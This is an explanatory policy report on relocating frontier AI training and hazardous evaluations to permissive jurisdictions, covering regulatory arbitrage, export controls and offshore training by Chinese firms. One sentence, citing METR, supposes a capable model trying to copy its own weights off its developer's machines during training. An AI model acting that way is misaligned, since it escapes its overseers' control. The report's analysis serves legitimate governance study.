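# Moving Risky AI Training and Testing to Countries with Weaker Oversight

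## What relocation means and which activities can move

In AI governance, relocation means carrying out an activity in another jurisdiction because of the rules at home. The activity moves from the home jurisdiction to the host jurisdiction. The concern is mostly with two activities. The first is training frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which usually takes a very large amount of computing. The second is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do or assist something seriously harmful, such as a cyberattack or the development of a weapon. Some possible hosts are permissive regimes, which do not regulate work that the home jurisdiction restricts, inspects or attaches liability to. Arranging an activity so that the lighter rules apply is called regulatory arbitrage, a term more familiar from banking and tax.

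Suppose a government forbids a training run until the developer has better safeguards, or forbids a hazardous test outright. The developer can drop the work, do it in another country, or, in the case of the training run, build the safeguards and start late. The chance that a restricted activity moves elsewhere instead of stopping is its displacement probability. Much of the disagreement over strict national rules is about how large this probability is.

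In the United States, a power to forbid training is still a proposal. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published five principles for federal legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, one would allow blocking the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release. In September a bipartisan group of senators discussed a narrower bill on blocking the release of dangerous models, but UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models* reports that Congress did not take it further.

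Existing American state laws require much less. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a developer to describe how it manages risk and to follow its own plan, but set no minimum standard for that plan. Such laws give developers little reason to relocate. If none leave California over SB 53, that is weak evidence about what they would do under a ban.

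*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment (roughly, how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay was voluntary, so it doesn't show how a company behaves when a government orders the pause and a competitor abroad keeps going.

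### Where harm can arise before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an essay from an organisation that tests AI models, compares frontier models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before anyone uses the technology. It contrasts these with products such as cars and toys, for which crash tests and choking tests are suitable because the risk from most consumer goods begins when they reach customers. If the comparison with pathogens and nuclear technology is right, the hazardous work is making and testing the models, which a developer can do in another country.

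The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages that need different inputs and are sometimes carried out by different developers. Developers first collect and filter data, and can remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Pre-training follows and gives the model its general abilities. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

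Pre-training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so the weights are worth stealing well before the company has a product to sell. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters for that reason. METR's essay also raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could misbehave during training, for instance by trying to copy its own weights off the company's machines.

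In the later stages of training, called post-training, developers shape how the model performs tasks by training it on specialised examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as requiring a moderate amount of computing and a great deal of labour. Developers can also use post-training to produce a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual safety filters and will assist with requests that the public version refuses.

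Some post-training is small enough to do almost anywhere, so it is easy to relocate. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. One report finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used, and less from making models bigger. A rule that covers only giant pre-training runs would therefore miss a growing share of what makes a model dangerous, and that share would be easier to move.

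Next the developer uses the model within the company, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls internal deployment. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, according to Delaney and colleagues, and Anthropic used an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues group the possible harms into sabotage of the company's own AI research, catastrophic misuse by insiders, and unauthorised copying of the weights. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public can't see enough even to measure the risks. Amodei's proposals also cover this stage and would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors.

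Dangerous-capability evaluations take place alongside these activities, and evaluators often have to remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do at its worst. Anthropic gave a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to participants in a virology trial and compared them with people who had an older model and people who had none. Such a trial provides information a developer badly needs, but it also gives an unfiltered model to people working on virology protocols, and a successful result may itself be a document too dangerous to share. Evaluators need access to a model, some expertise and perhaps a laboratory, which is far less than a pre-training run needs.

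Release is the last step, and some models never reach it. In April 2026 Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it had been using the model for weeks. This limits market-access rules, which apply to a product because someone sells or uses it in a territory, even if the developer made it in a foreign data centre. These rules do not apply if there is no product.

The hazards along this path are physical or informational. A physical hazard acts through matter or energy and harms the people nearby first. For example, if an evaluator has volunteers follow a model's instructions in a laboratory with a live pathogen, a spill endangers the people in the building before anyone else. An informational hazard lies in knowledge, data or model weights, which people can copy and use anywhere. Stolen weights are the clearest AI example, because the thief can fine-tune away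 the safety measures and run the model in any country with enough computers. A government therefore has much more to gain from sending physical hazards abroad than informational ones.

### Five ways to move the work

The most drastic option is to move the company itself, including its headquarters, its legal seat and at least its key staff. Companies that threaten to relocate usually mean this kind of move. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for lighter rules, describes industry testimony about founders and firms leaving for the United States, Dubai and other places that seem friendlier to innovation.

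A company can also stay where it is and build a data centre abroad. Its researchers don't move, but the chips, buildings and power connection are in the host country. Construction takes time, so this is a poor response to a rule that takes effect next month.

Renting computers abroad is quicker. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud companies as a point of regulatory control, distinguishes firms that relocate their businesses from firms "simply moving their workloads" to places with lower standards. Some developers already do their pre-training on computers owned by specialised providers, and for them moving may be as simple as changing the data centre named in the contract.

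Moving an activity elsewhere may not remove it from the reach of the original jurisdiction's law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a suit under Illinois's biometric privacy law in which Google argued that its conduct had taken place in the cloud and on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, focusing instead on the source of the photographs, which Illinois residents had taken and uploaded from an Illinois internet address.

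A fourth route is to hire a foreign contractor, whose employees do the work under their own country's law. Developers have long sent data labelling abroad, probably because wages are lower there. That practice doesn't show an intention to escape safety rules, but a developer could use the existing contracts and habits for a hazardous evaluation.

Finally, a company can make a different legal entity, such as a subsidiary or partner, the developer on paper without moving the people or machines. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists shifting functions across organisational or jurisdictional boundaries among the normal responses of regulated firms, and calls such responses rational rather than pathological. Changing the developer on paper avoids a rule only if the rule depends on who does the work. It does not avoid a rule that covers everything inside a country's borders.

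Firms can combine these routes, and an early statement of the concern about relocation, Nussbaum's *Offshore* (2023), focused on such combinations. It compared the future of AI regulation with offshore finance, where chains of trusts and shell companies in different countries evade the tax authorities in each one. Nussbaum imagined a firm that wants to use a text-generating model without safeguards to swing an election in a neighbouring country, something its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm under licence from an Irish firm, the training data come from a country with weak privacy law, the computers are in a leased data centre in Brazil, and the profits go to a shell company in Guernsey. He also compared AI with shipping. Large ships are massive and easy to track, yet their owners register a disproportionate number of them in Panama and Liberia, under "flags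 of convenience", to avoid safety and labour rules. He argued that digital assets such as AI systems will be even harder to constrain.

Nussbaum was making a prediction in June 2023, more than a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force, and he had no case of an AI company doing what he described. The closest example in his essay is OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy, which took a product out of a strict jurisdiction but moved no work. He also conceded that the most effective systems of the day belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, and he expected the trouble to come as models got smaller and spread to less constrained owners. Distillation has partly confirmed this. The shipping comparison is weaker than it looks for frontier pre-training, because a ship only has to change its registration. A training run moved abroad only on paper still uses the same building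 and power supply, and an inspector with authority over the building can enter it.

### Why the work goes abroad

A company may have at least three reasons for filling a foreign data centre with its training runs, and the data centre looks the same from outside whichever reason applies. People who write about relocation often treat these reasons as one.

The first motive is to escape safety oversight. This is the motive in Nussbaum's story and in OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports and criticises that warning. The rules OpenAI was warning about would burden OpenAI itself, so its forecast deserves somewhat less trust, though it could still be right.

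Another reason to move work abroad is to get scarce inputs, above all chips and electric power. A developer that cannot buy enough advanced chips at home may rent them abroad, and would do so even if its own government had no safety rules. Amodei's proposals include cutting off remote access from China to data centres, to limit who can use the chips. Such moves fit the definition of relocation only loosely, because if rules cause them at all, those rules are often another jurisdiction's.

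The third motive is almost the reverse of the first. A developer or evaluator may go abroad to find a place that expressly authorises the work, because the law at home is unclear and nobody there will give a clear answer. The EU's regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which a national authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system, offer something similar. This motive can turn into a wish to escape strict oversight. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that some developers may be drawn to whichever sandbox they think is least stringent.

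Asking what would bring the work back helps distinguish the motives for moving it. If more chips or cheaper power would bring it back, relaxing safety rules at home would change nothing, and the case is not evidence that strict rules drive work away. If a clear permit would bring it back, the home government could keep its standards and issue permits faster. The case supports the argument that safety rules push hazards abroad only if weaker oversight would bring the work back. Even regulatory arbitrage can be unrelated to safety. Yew and colleagues suggest that firms may move training out of the EU because it is uncertain whether EU copyright law applies to training done elsewhere.

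That suggestion is a hypothesis. Yew and colleagues list ways a firm might keep to the letter of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose, but they acknowledge that little evidence had yet been documented of firms doing so. The Act was new and firms were still working out their response, so the paper relies on older cases from other fields, such as a car maker that removed seats from imported vehicles to change their legal category. The following sections therefore sort documented moves by motive and treat threats and forecasts separately.

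## When moving pays, and what a developer must take with it

A developer that faces a strict rule can compare what it would save by doing the work elsewhere with what the move would cost. Relocation pays when

*C + D + L > M + A + R*

The savings are on the left. C is the cost of compliance, D is the value of avoiding delay, and L is the liability avoided. On the right, M is the cost of moving, A is the loss of market access, and R is retaliation, such as fines or cancelled government contracts. L, A and R are uncertain, so each is an expected value, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

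D is easy to overstate. Building a data centre abroad takes far longer than a six-week delay, so the developer gains only if it can rent existing computers or expects the same delay on many later runs. A ban can make the left side very large, because a developer that complies must give up whatever the project would have earned. A valuable enough project could therefore justify an expensive move.

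The inequality compares moving with obeying the rule, but some projects would lose money either way, and the developer drops them. The displacement probability is therefore the share of affected projects for which moving is better than both obeying and dropping the project. It will differ between giant training runs and small tests, so a single figure for all AI work would mean little.

The table works through two cases. All the figures are illustrative, and none is an estimate of a real company's costs.

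| | Large developer | Testing contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved | $0.4bn | $1.5m |
| Delay avoided | $1.2bn | $1.5m |
| Expected liability avoided | $0.2bn | $0.5m |
| **Total saved** | **$1.8bn** | **$3.5m** |
| Moving cost | $2bn | $0.7m |
| Expected loss of market | 20% chance of losing $20bn = $4bn | none |
| Expected penalties | none | 10% chance of a $5m fine = $0.5m |
| **Total cost** | **$6bn** | **$1.2m** |
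| Result | stays | moves |

The large developer would stay even if it ran no risk of losing its market, because moving would cost more than it saved. If the developer could rent everything it needed abroad and move for free, it would still stay unless the chance of losing the market fell below 9%, since 9% of $20bn is the $1.8bn it would save. A credible threat to close the market can therefore be enough to keep a company with large sales there from moving.

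The contractor sells a test report, perhaps to a single client, so the home government has no market to close and would have to rely on penalties. If it catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $28m before moving stops being profitable. A small firm might go bankrupt before paying that much, which limits how much any fine can deter it. Catching more offenders would allow a smaller fine, but a $5m fine would be enough only if the government caught more than half of them.

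### How governments and companies answer each other

The terms on the right depend on what the home government does after the company moves. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe this as a three-step game. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct inside its borders. Companies then either adapt their products to comply or evade the rule by moving the activity somewhere with lighter rules. If they evade, the government either tolerates this or extends the rule to conduct abroad. The steps can repeat several times.

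Governments start with local rules because they already have agencies, staff and police powers at home, and enforcing a law in another country is expensive. Local rules are harder to enforce when the thing they regulate is easy to supply from a distance. A state can stop cars at a port, but drugs are small, valuable and easy to disguise, so smuggling them can be profitable. Digital services don't pass through a port, and online gambling companies have long served countries that forbid gambling.

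Lancieri and colleagues cite Google Books as an example of a company choosing where to produce something because of the local law. Google made sure that the books were scanned in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence to copyright claims, and American courts accepted the defence. Europeans could use the service, but copyright law is territorial, and the copying that might have broken EU law had happened outside the EU. The case closely resembles AI training because Google carried out the legally risky step in one country and offered the finished product in another. It also gives some support to Yew and colleagues' suggestion that firms may train outside the EU because of copyright, even though the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

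Governments have closed such gaps before. American and European competition authorities first policed cartels at home and now pursue agreements made anywhere if they raise domestic prices. The AI Act likewise covers providers outside the EU whose systems affect the EU market, though Yew and colleagues argue that opportunities for regulatory arbitrage remain.

The local version of the game has four possible outcomes. The government may decide not to regulate, perhaps because policing evasion would cost more than the rule is worth. Companies may comply. Some may comply while others get away with evasion. Or companies may leave the market. According to Lancieri and colleagues, evasion seems relatively rare even among firms that deliver digital goods, partly because the firms know that a government can extend its reach. They base this judgement on examples and don't count how many firms moved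 and how many stayed.

In a second version of the game, host governments are also players. A company that saves money by moving can share some of the savings with its host through wages and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules light. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and passed some of the costs to other EU countries. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with incentives of their own. Companies can therefore help create the permissive regimes they use, which lowers M and R for the next company to arrive.

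The global game can also end in four ways. Countries may accept each other's different rules, agree on common ones, see companies adopt one strict jurisdiction's rules everywhere (the "Brussels effect"), or insist on their own rules even if that splits the market (fragmentation). For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmentation, with occasional cooperation among allies, because governments think too much is at stake to let a foreign power write their rules.

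A shorter account of the same work applies the game to President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. It calls the order a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. The permissive host may therefore be the country with the most chips and capital, and a European developer moving there would give up very little.

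The game fits products better than it fits hazardous work. Lancieri and colleagues define evasion as moving an activity abroad while still hoping to supply customers in the original country. A developer that trains a model for its own research, or an evaluator that tests one for a foreign client, may have no such customers, in which case the government can't respond with a market-access rule in the third step.

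### What has to cross the border

M depends on what the work needs. A pre-training run needs chips, electricity, data, skilled staff and a great deal of money. The run creates the model's weights in the host country, so the developer mainly has to get them out afterwards. For an evaluation, the weights already exist, and the developer has to send them to the evaluator or give the evaluator remote access to them.

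Chips are the hardest item to secure. Most AI training runs on chips called GPUs. Roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance was in the United States and about 15% was in China, according to 2025 data from the research organisation Epoch AI, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). That leaves about a tenth for all other countries together. A large developer looking for a third country must therefore choose from that tenth, much of which other customers already use.

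An older census shows that the kind of chip matters as well as the number. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) went through the websites of six large cloud providers in October 2023 and listed every "cloud region", a cluster of connected data centres that customers can choose by location. They found 101 regions with GPUs, of which China had 27, the United States 22 and the whole EU 11. But only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for common AI training. Eight of those were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. Most countries had no public cloud region of any kind.

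The locations in the census are out of date, and it counted regions without knowing how many chips each held. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' interviewees said that the number varies greatly and that cloud companies keep it highly confidential. Some regions can let only a few customers run GPUs at once, or can train only models of a limited size in a reasonable time. Even a developer that rents its computers may have only a handful of data centres to choose from for a frontier run.

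A developer that wanted to take its own chips abroad would need permission to export them or a way to smuggle them. Gomes cites a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160m worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months. The US Department of Justice had broken it up by December 2025. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $160m would buy around 5,000 chips, which would be useful to a smaller developer but far too few for a frontier company.

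A developer can't ship a grid connection, so the host country must be able to supply electricity where the chips are. This favours countries that have already built data centres. It also gives the host government some power over the developer, because a government that can cut the supply can renegotiate the terms after the developer has spent its money.

Staff can travel or operate the computers remotely from their home country. Remote work keeps M low, but the home government can still question or prosecute the employees. Money is also easy to move until a government objects. After that, the developer's ability to move it depends on whether its banks and investors need that government's goodwill.

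Training data and weights are files that can be moved quickly. A model with one trillion parameters, or individual weights, takes up 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits) if the developer stores each weight in two bytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can send them in 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes. At a hundredth of that speed, which many homes have, the transfer takes just under two days. A training set is larger, but the fast connection could still carry 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) in about 13 hours, since at four bytes each they come to 60 terabytes. Developers still need a continuing supply of new data because language and the world keep changing, and Lancieri and colleagues compare data collection to maintenance for that reason.

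These calculations assume that nobody is trying to stop the transfer. A company that fears theft can limit how much data leaves its machines. Those limits would also slow down a rogue team inside the company, but not the company itself.

A developer needs the easily inspected items mostly for making a frontier model, and using one requires only the item that is nearly impossible to inspect. Border checks therefore give a government a reasonable chance of keeping a large pre-training run at home, but little chance of keeping an evaluation or a small round of post-training on an existing model there.

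### Whether an American frontier company could leave

The United States hosts most of the chips and most of the leading developers, so how much risky AI work could move abroad depends heavily on whether US companies could leave. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop them and probably would. The essay considers companies that want to leave for any reason, including political pressure and strict federal rules on catastrophic risk.

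The paper argues that a company would still be within the US government's reach if it moved its headquarters abroad but kept renting from American cloud providers. To become independent, it would also have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

The president could stop the chips from leaving the country with export controls, which are laws that require permission before goods, software or technical information go abroad. Advanced AI chips already fall under the Export Administration Regulations, and the executive branch can change what those regulations cover. A company can't avoid them by keeping ownership of the chips, because taking a controlled item out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it.

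For money and weights, Redwood Research cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president freeze assets or block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Presidents have read that condition broadly. Redwood argues that even a company that left its chips behind would almost certainly have to deal with foreign banks, landlords or suppliers, which would bring it under the law. Neither power needs a new vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison.

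A company also could not leave unnoticed, because it would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of employees. The essay estimates that it would have to move millions of chips, while smugglers usually deal in batches of a few thousand. Its banks, cloud providers and shippers would face penalties for helping.

The remaining option is to abandon everything and start again abroad. Individual researchers could probably do this with their own savings. But they would lose the weights and most of their investors, and any bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to turn them away. The American government could also press chip manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, not to supply them. Redwood Research concludes that a company would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

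The argument makes R in the inequality enormous. It is convincing for the case it describes, an entire frontier company trying to escape all American control against the president's wishes. It gained some support in June 2026, when the American government blocked foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. *Pröll forciert Ansiedelung eines KI-Giganten in EU* (Frings, 2026), an Austrian news report, describes the measure as an export-control order. The executive was evidently willing to use such powers on models as well as chips, and against a leading American company. The Recursive, a technology news site, reports that the ban disrupted businesses and governments across Europe and that Washington lifted it within weeks. A government can therefore impose such a measure quickly, but keeping it in place is harder when it cuts off paying customers.

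The argument is weaker when a company wants to move only part of its work. A developer that objects to one American rule only has to do one job where the rule doesn't apply, and can stay within reach of American banks, tax authorities and the president. Sending a model to a foreign laboratory for a test doesn't require moving large numbers of staff or millions of chips. It wouldn't make front-page news and might not alarm national security officials. The government might have the legal power to stop the test, but it would first have to learn of it and consider it worth stopping.

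Another gap is the essay's brief treatment of gradual expansion. Redwood Research expects a slow transfer of employees and data centres to provoke a substantial backlash too. Its best evidence is a Biden administration rule that would have made companies keep at least half of their computing in the United States. The Trump administration rescinded that rule. Redwood Research grants that the Trump administration has also been more lenient about exporting chips, and argues that exports differ from a departure because American chip companies profit from them. But those companies also profit when an American developer runs a data centre abroad. A developer could build one with official approval, for reasons of power or cost, and use it years later for a run that a new rule forbids at home, without any single step looking like a departure. Redwood Research says it found no good estimates of where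 every frontier company's computing is, so outsiders would have trouble telling how far such a shift had gone.

Redwood assumes the president would rather keep a company than lose it. But a president who values the American lead that highly might prefer to weaken the rule, and then nothing would move and the hazard would remain. Courts may also intervene. They had recently ruled against President Trump's tariffs, but the essay sets those rulings aside on the ground that tariffs are taxes, while a block on a transaction is an absolute restriction. The distinction seems fair, though no court has tested it on an AI company trying to leave.

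This argument applies only to moves out of the United States. Export controls don't stop a developer from moving from California to Texas, so they don't help a state enforce its law. They also don't help the EU or Britain if a developer leaves for the United States, where the president would presumably welcome it.

### Threats to leave and what followed

If Redwood Research is right, threatening to relocate gives American companies little bargaining power. They have used the threat against regulation before, and the record suggests that it has been easy to make and that no company has had to carry it out.

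In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave, and in September it announced an office in Dublin. Leaving would have meant withdrawing from the EU market without moving any frontier training, which OpenAI already did in the United States.

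Companies have made smaller withdrawals. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta chose not to release their latest AI models in Europe because of what one of them called its unpredictable regulatory environment. Google and Meta had earlier left China over the government's requirements. Leaving a market as large as the EU altogether is harder. Bertuzzi and Miller (2026), in *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory ‘sandwich’*, describe Europe as so large and profitable that it is hard to do without, which pushes companies to comply. This pressure is an effect of A, the market-access term.

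California's experience is more ambiguous. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safeguards in the development of the largest models. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned in a letter that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced it, replied that this made no sense, because the bill also applied to companies with headquarters elsewhere. Wiener had the stronger argument, but the governor vetoed the bill. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the veto to pressure from technology companies that invoked the innovation race. The following year California enacted the milder SB 53. In January 2026 Bertuzzi and Miller still described the state as the home of most of the world's leading AI companies.

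OpenAI told a House of Lords committee, in evidence published in January 2024, that training the leading models of the day without copyrighted material would be impossible. It warned about what strict copyright law would prevent but did not say it would leave. A country that hosts little frontier training has few training runs to lose, though it may lose the chance to attract them.

When a threat to leave works, nobody learns whether it was sincere, so this record can't show that such threats are empty. SB 1047 never took effect, so no company had to choose between obeying it and moving. The laws that survive tend to be ones that companies can accept. The record does show that a company can get some of the benefit of relocating without incurring M, by making lawmakers believe that the inequality holds. Lawmakers would do well to ask for the figures and to ask which activity the company would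 move.

Supporters of regulation have also given this warning. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards and possible licences for frontier models, and listed as one difficulty that developers might move to avoid such rules. They had no cases to study, because they wrote before the AI Act was law and before any American state had regulated frontier models.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, rejects much of the reasoning behind such fears. Abiri mainly disputes the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win an AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that a lead gained this way doesn't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows toward regulated markets.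 Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, including a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

Abiri's point about short leads is strong as advice to governments, because an advantage of a few months doesn't justify a permanent loss of safeguards. The point is less useful for predicting what a company will do, because a company whose rivals are a few months behind may value those months very highly. Short leads could even make D larger.

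The claim about investment is harder to accept. The Recursive reports, without giving a source, that private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times that in the EU. The gap has many causes besides regulation, but it hardly suggests that stricter rules attract investment. Environmental law is also an imperfect guide, because most of the rules in those studies raised costs only modestly, so firms could absorb them and stay. A rule that forbids a training run for a year would be harder to absorb. For ordinary duties such as risk assessments and reports, though, the environmental studies are the best large body of evidence available, and they support Abiri.

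Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, made a similar argument after the American block on Anthropic's models. In a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, he proposed exploring "the strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic within the EU. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reports that he offered legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suit the company, a list that does not include lighter safety rules. Pröll was trying to attract a developer to the jurisdiction with the AI Act, away from a home government that had abruptly cut off its foreign customers.

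Pröll did not say in his letter how Anthropic could take up the invitation, though he acknowledged that people would doubt whether it was possible. They might doubt it because, as The Recursive explains, a company can move its offices, staff and legal seat to Europe and still depend on American chips and cloud providers. A government can put pressure on a company by controlling just one of the things it depends on. The site puts the American share of Europe's cloud market at around 70%, again without a source. An offer of legal stability is worth most to a developer that can bring its computing power with it or find enough of it in the new country, and Europe had only a small part of the world's supply.

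## How Chinese developers moved training to foreign data centres

Chinese companies have trained AI models in south-east Asian data centres, reportedly to use the most powerful chips, which American export controls kept out of China. This is the best-documented case of AI training moving across borders because of a legal barrier. No report of the moves describes a company trying to escape safety oversight, so the case can show how quickly training can move and what can stop it, but not whether safety rules lead companies to move it.

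The United States withheld something the training needed, so the companies went to countries where they could still get it. China did not forbid the training.

### Renting what they could not buy

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the restrictions a year later. From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. A Chinese company therefore couldn't get round the controls by having a subsidiary in Singapore buy the chips. The Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that the licence requirement still applied, according to a law firm's note to clients, Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered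 entities* (2026).

The 2023 requirement covered chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power to a Chinese customer. As The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, Chinese companies apparently could rent time on the best chips, though they could not lawfully buy them. The Bureau had encouraged this reading. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

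In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and it added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Chinese developers could still rent advanced chips in foreign data centres.

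*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal report by Huang and Lin (2025), describes how four Chinese engineers took training data to Malaysia. In early March 2025 they flew there from Beijing with 60 hard drives in their suitcases, 15 in each. The drives held 80 terabytes of data, including images, video clips and spreadsheets. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. The engineers loaded the data and planned to take the finished model home.

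A connection of 10 gigabits a second would have carried 80 terabytes in about 18 hours, so the company presumably lacked one or preferred not to use it. If each server held eight chips, as is common, the company had rented about 2,400 chips. That is a substantial cluster, but frontier pre-training uses tens of thousands of chips. Malaysia's government did not confirm the story at the time. In June 2025 it was still checking the press reports, according to AFP's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

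Larger companies followed the same route. In April 2025 the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made specifically for China. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that offshore training rose steadily afterwards. The Irish Times carried the report that November as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), which names Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies training their latest language models in south-east Asia. TechSpot lists Singapore and Malaysia among the locations and adds that foreign companies owned the data centres. OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* quotes one Singapore operator, who called the region an obvious choice for companies that needed the best chips and said "it's all legally compliant".

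These reports depend heavily on anonymous sources, and they don't give the number of chips involved or the share of each company's training that went abroad. They do agree that the motive was access to chips, and the case of DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, is consistent with that. DeepSeek continued to train its models in China. According to *Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI training to Southeast Asia amid US chip bans* (2025), it had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the restrictions and worked closely with Chinese chipmakers. DeepSeek is subject to the same Chinese AI rules as Alibaba and ByteDance, so if those rules had been driving training out of the country, it would have had a reason to leave too. DeepSeek is only one company, but its supply of chips set it apart from the other two.

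### The rule of November 2026

The United States closed this loophole with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that the Bureau brought into force on 19 November 2026, with public comment open until 19 January 2027. The Bureau says it wants to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips remotely to train advanced models, which it fears could assist weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. The rule is based on these national security concerns and sets no safety standard for the training itself.

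The restricted customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give these companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

Total processing performance is a score for a chip's maximum speed. It is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

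*990 × 16 = 15,840*

and the threshold is equivalent to

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips.*

Press reports round this to 750. The H100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but each is half as long, so the score is the same. The score also doesn't account for memory. TechCrunch, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), gives the same figure for the H200, a later chip with more memory.

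Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. They would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵, the number of training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A threshold of 750 H100s is therefore low enough to catch any attempt at frontier pre-training, but it still allows a good deal of post-training. If the servers in Huang and Lin's story held eight H100s each, they had about three times that many chips.

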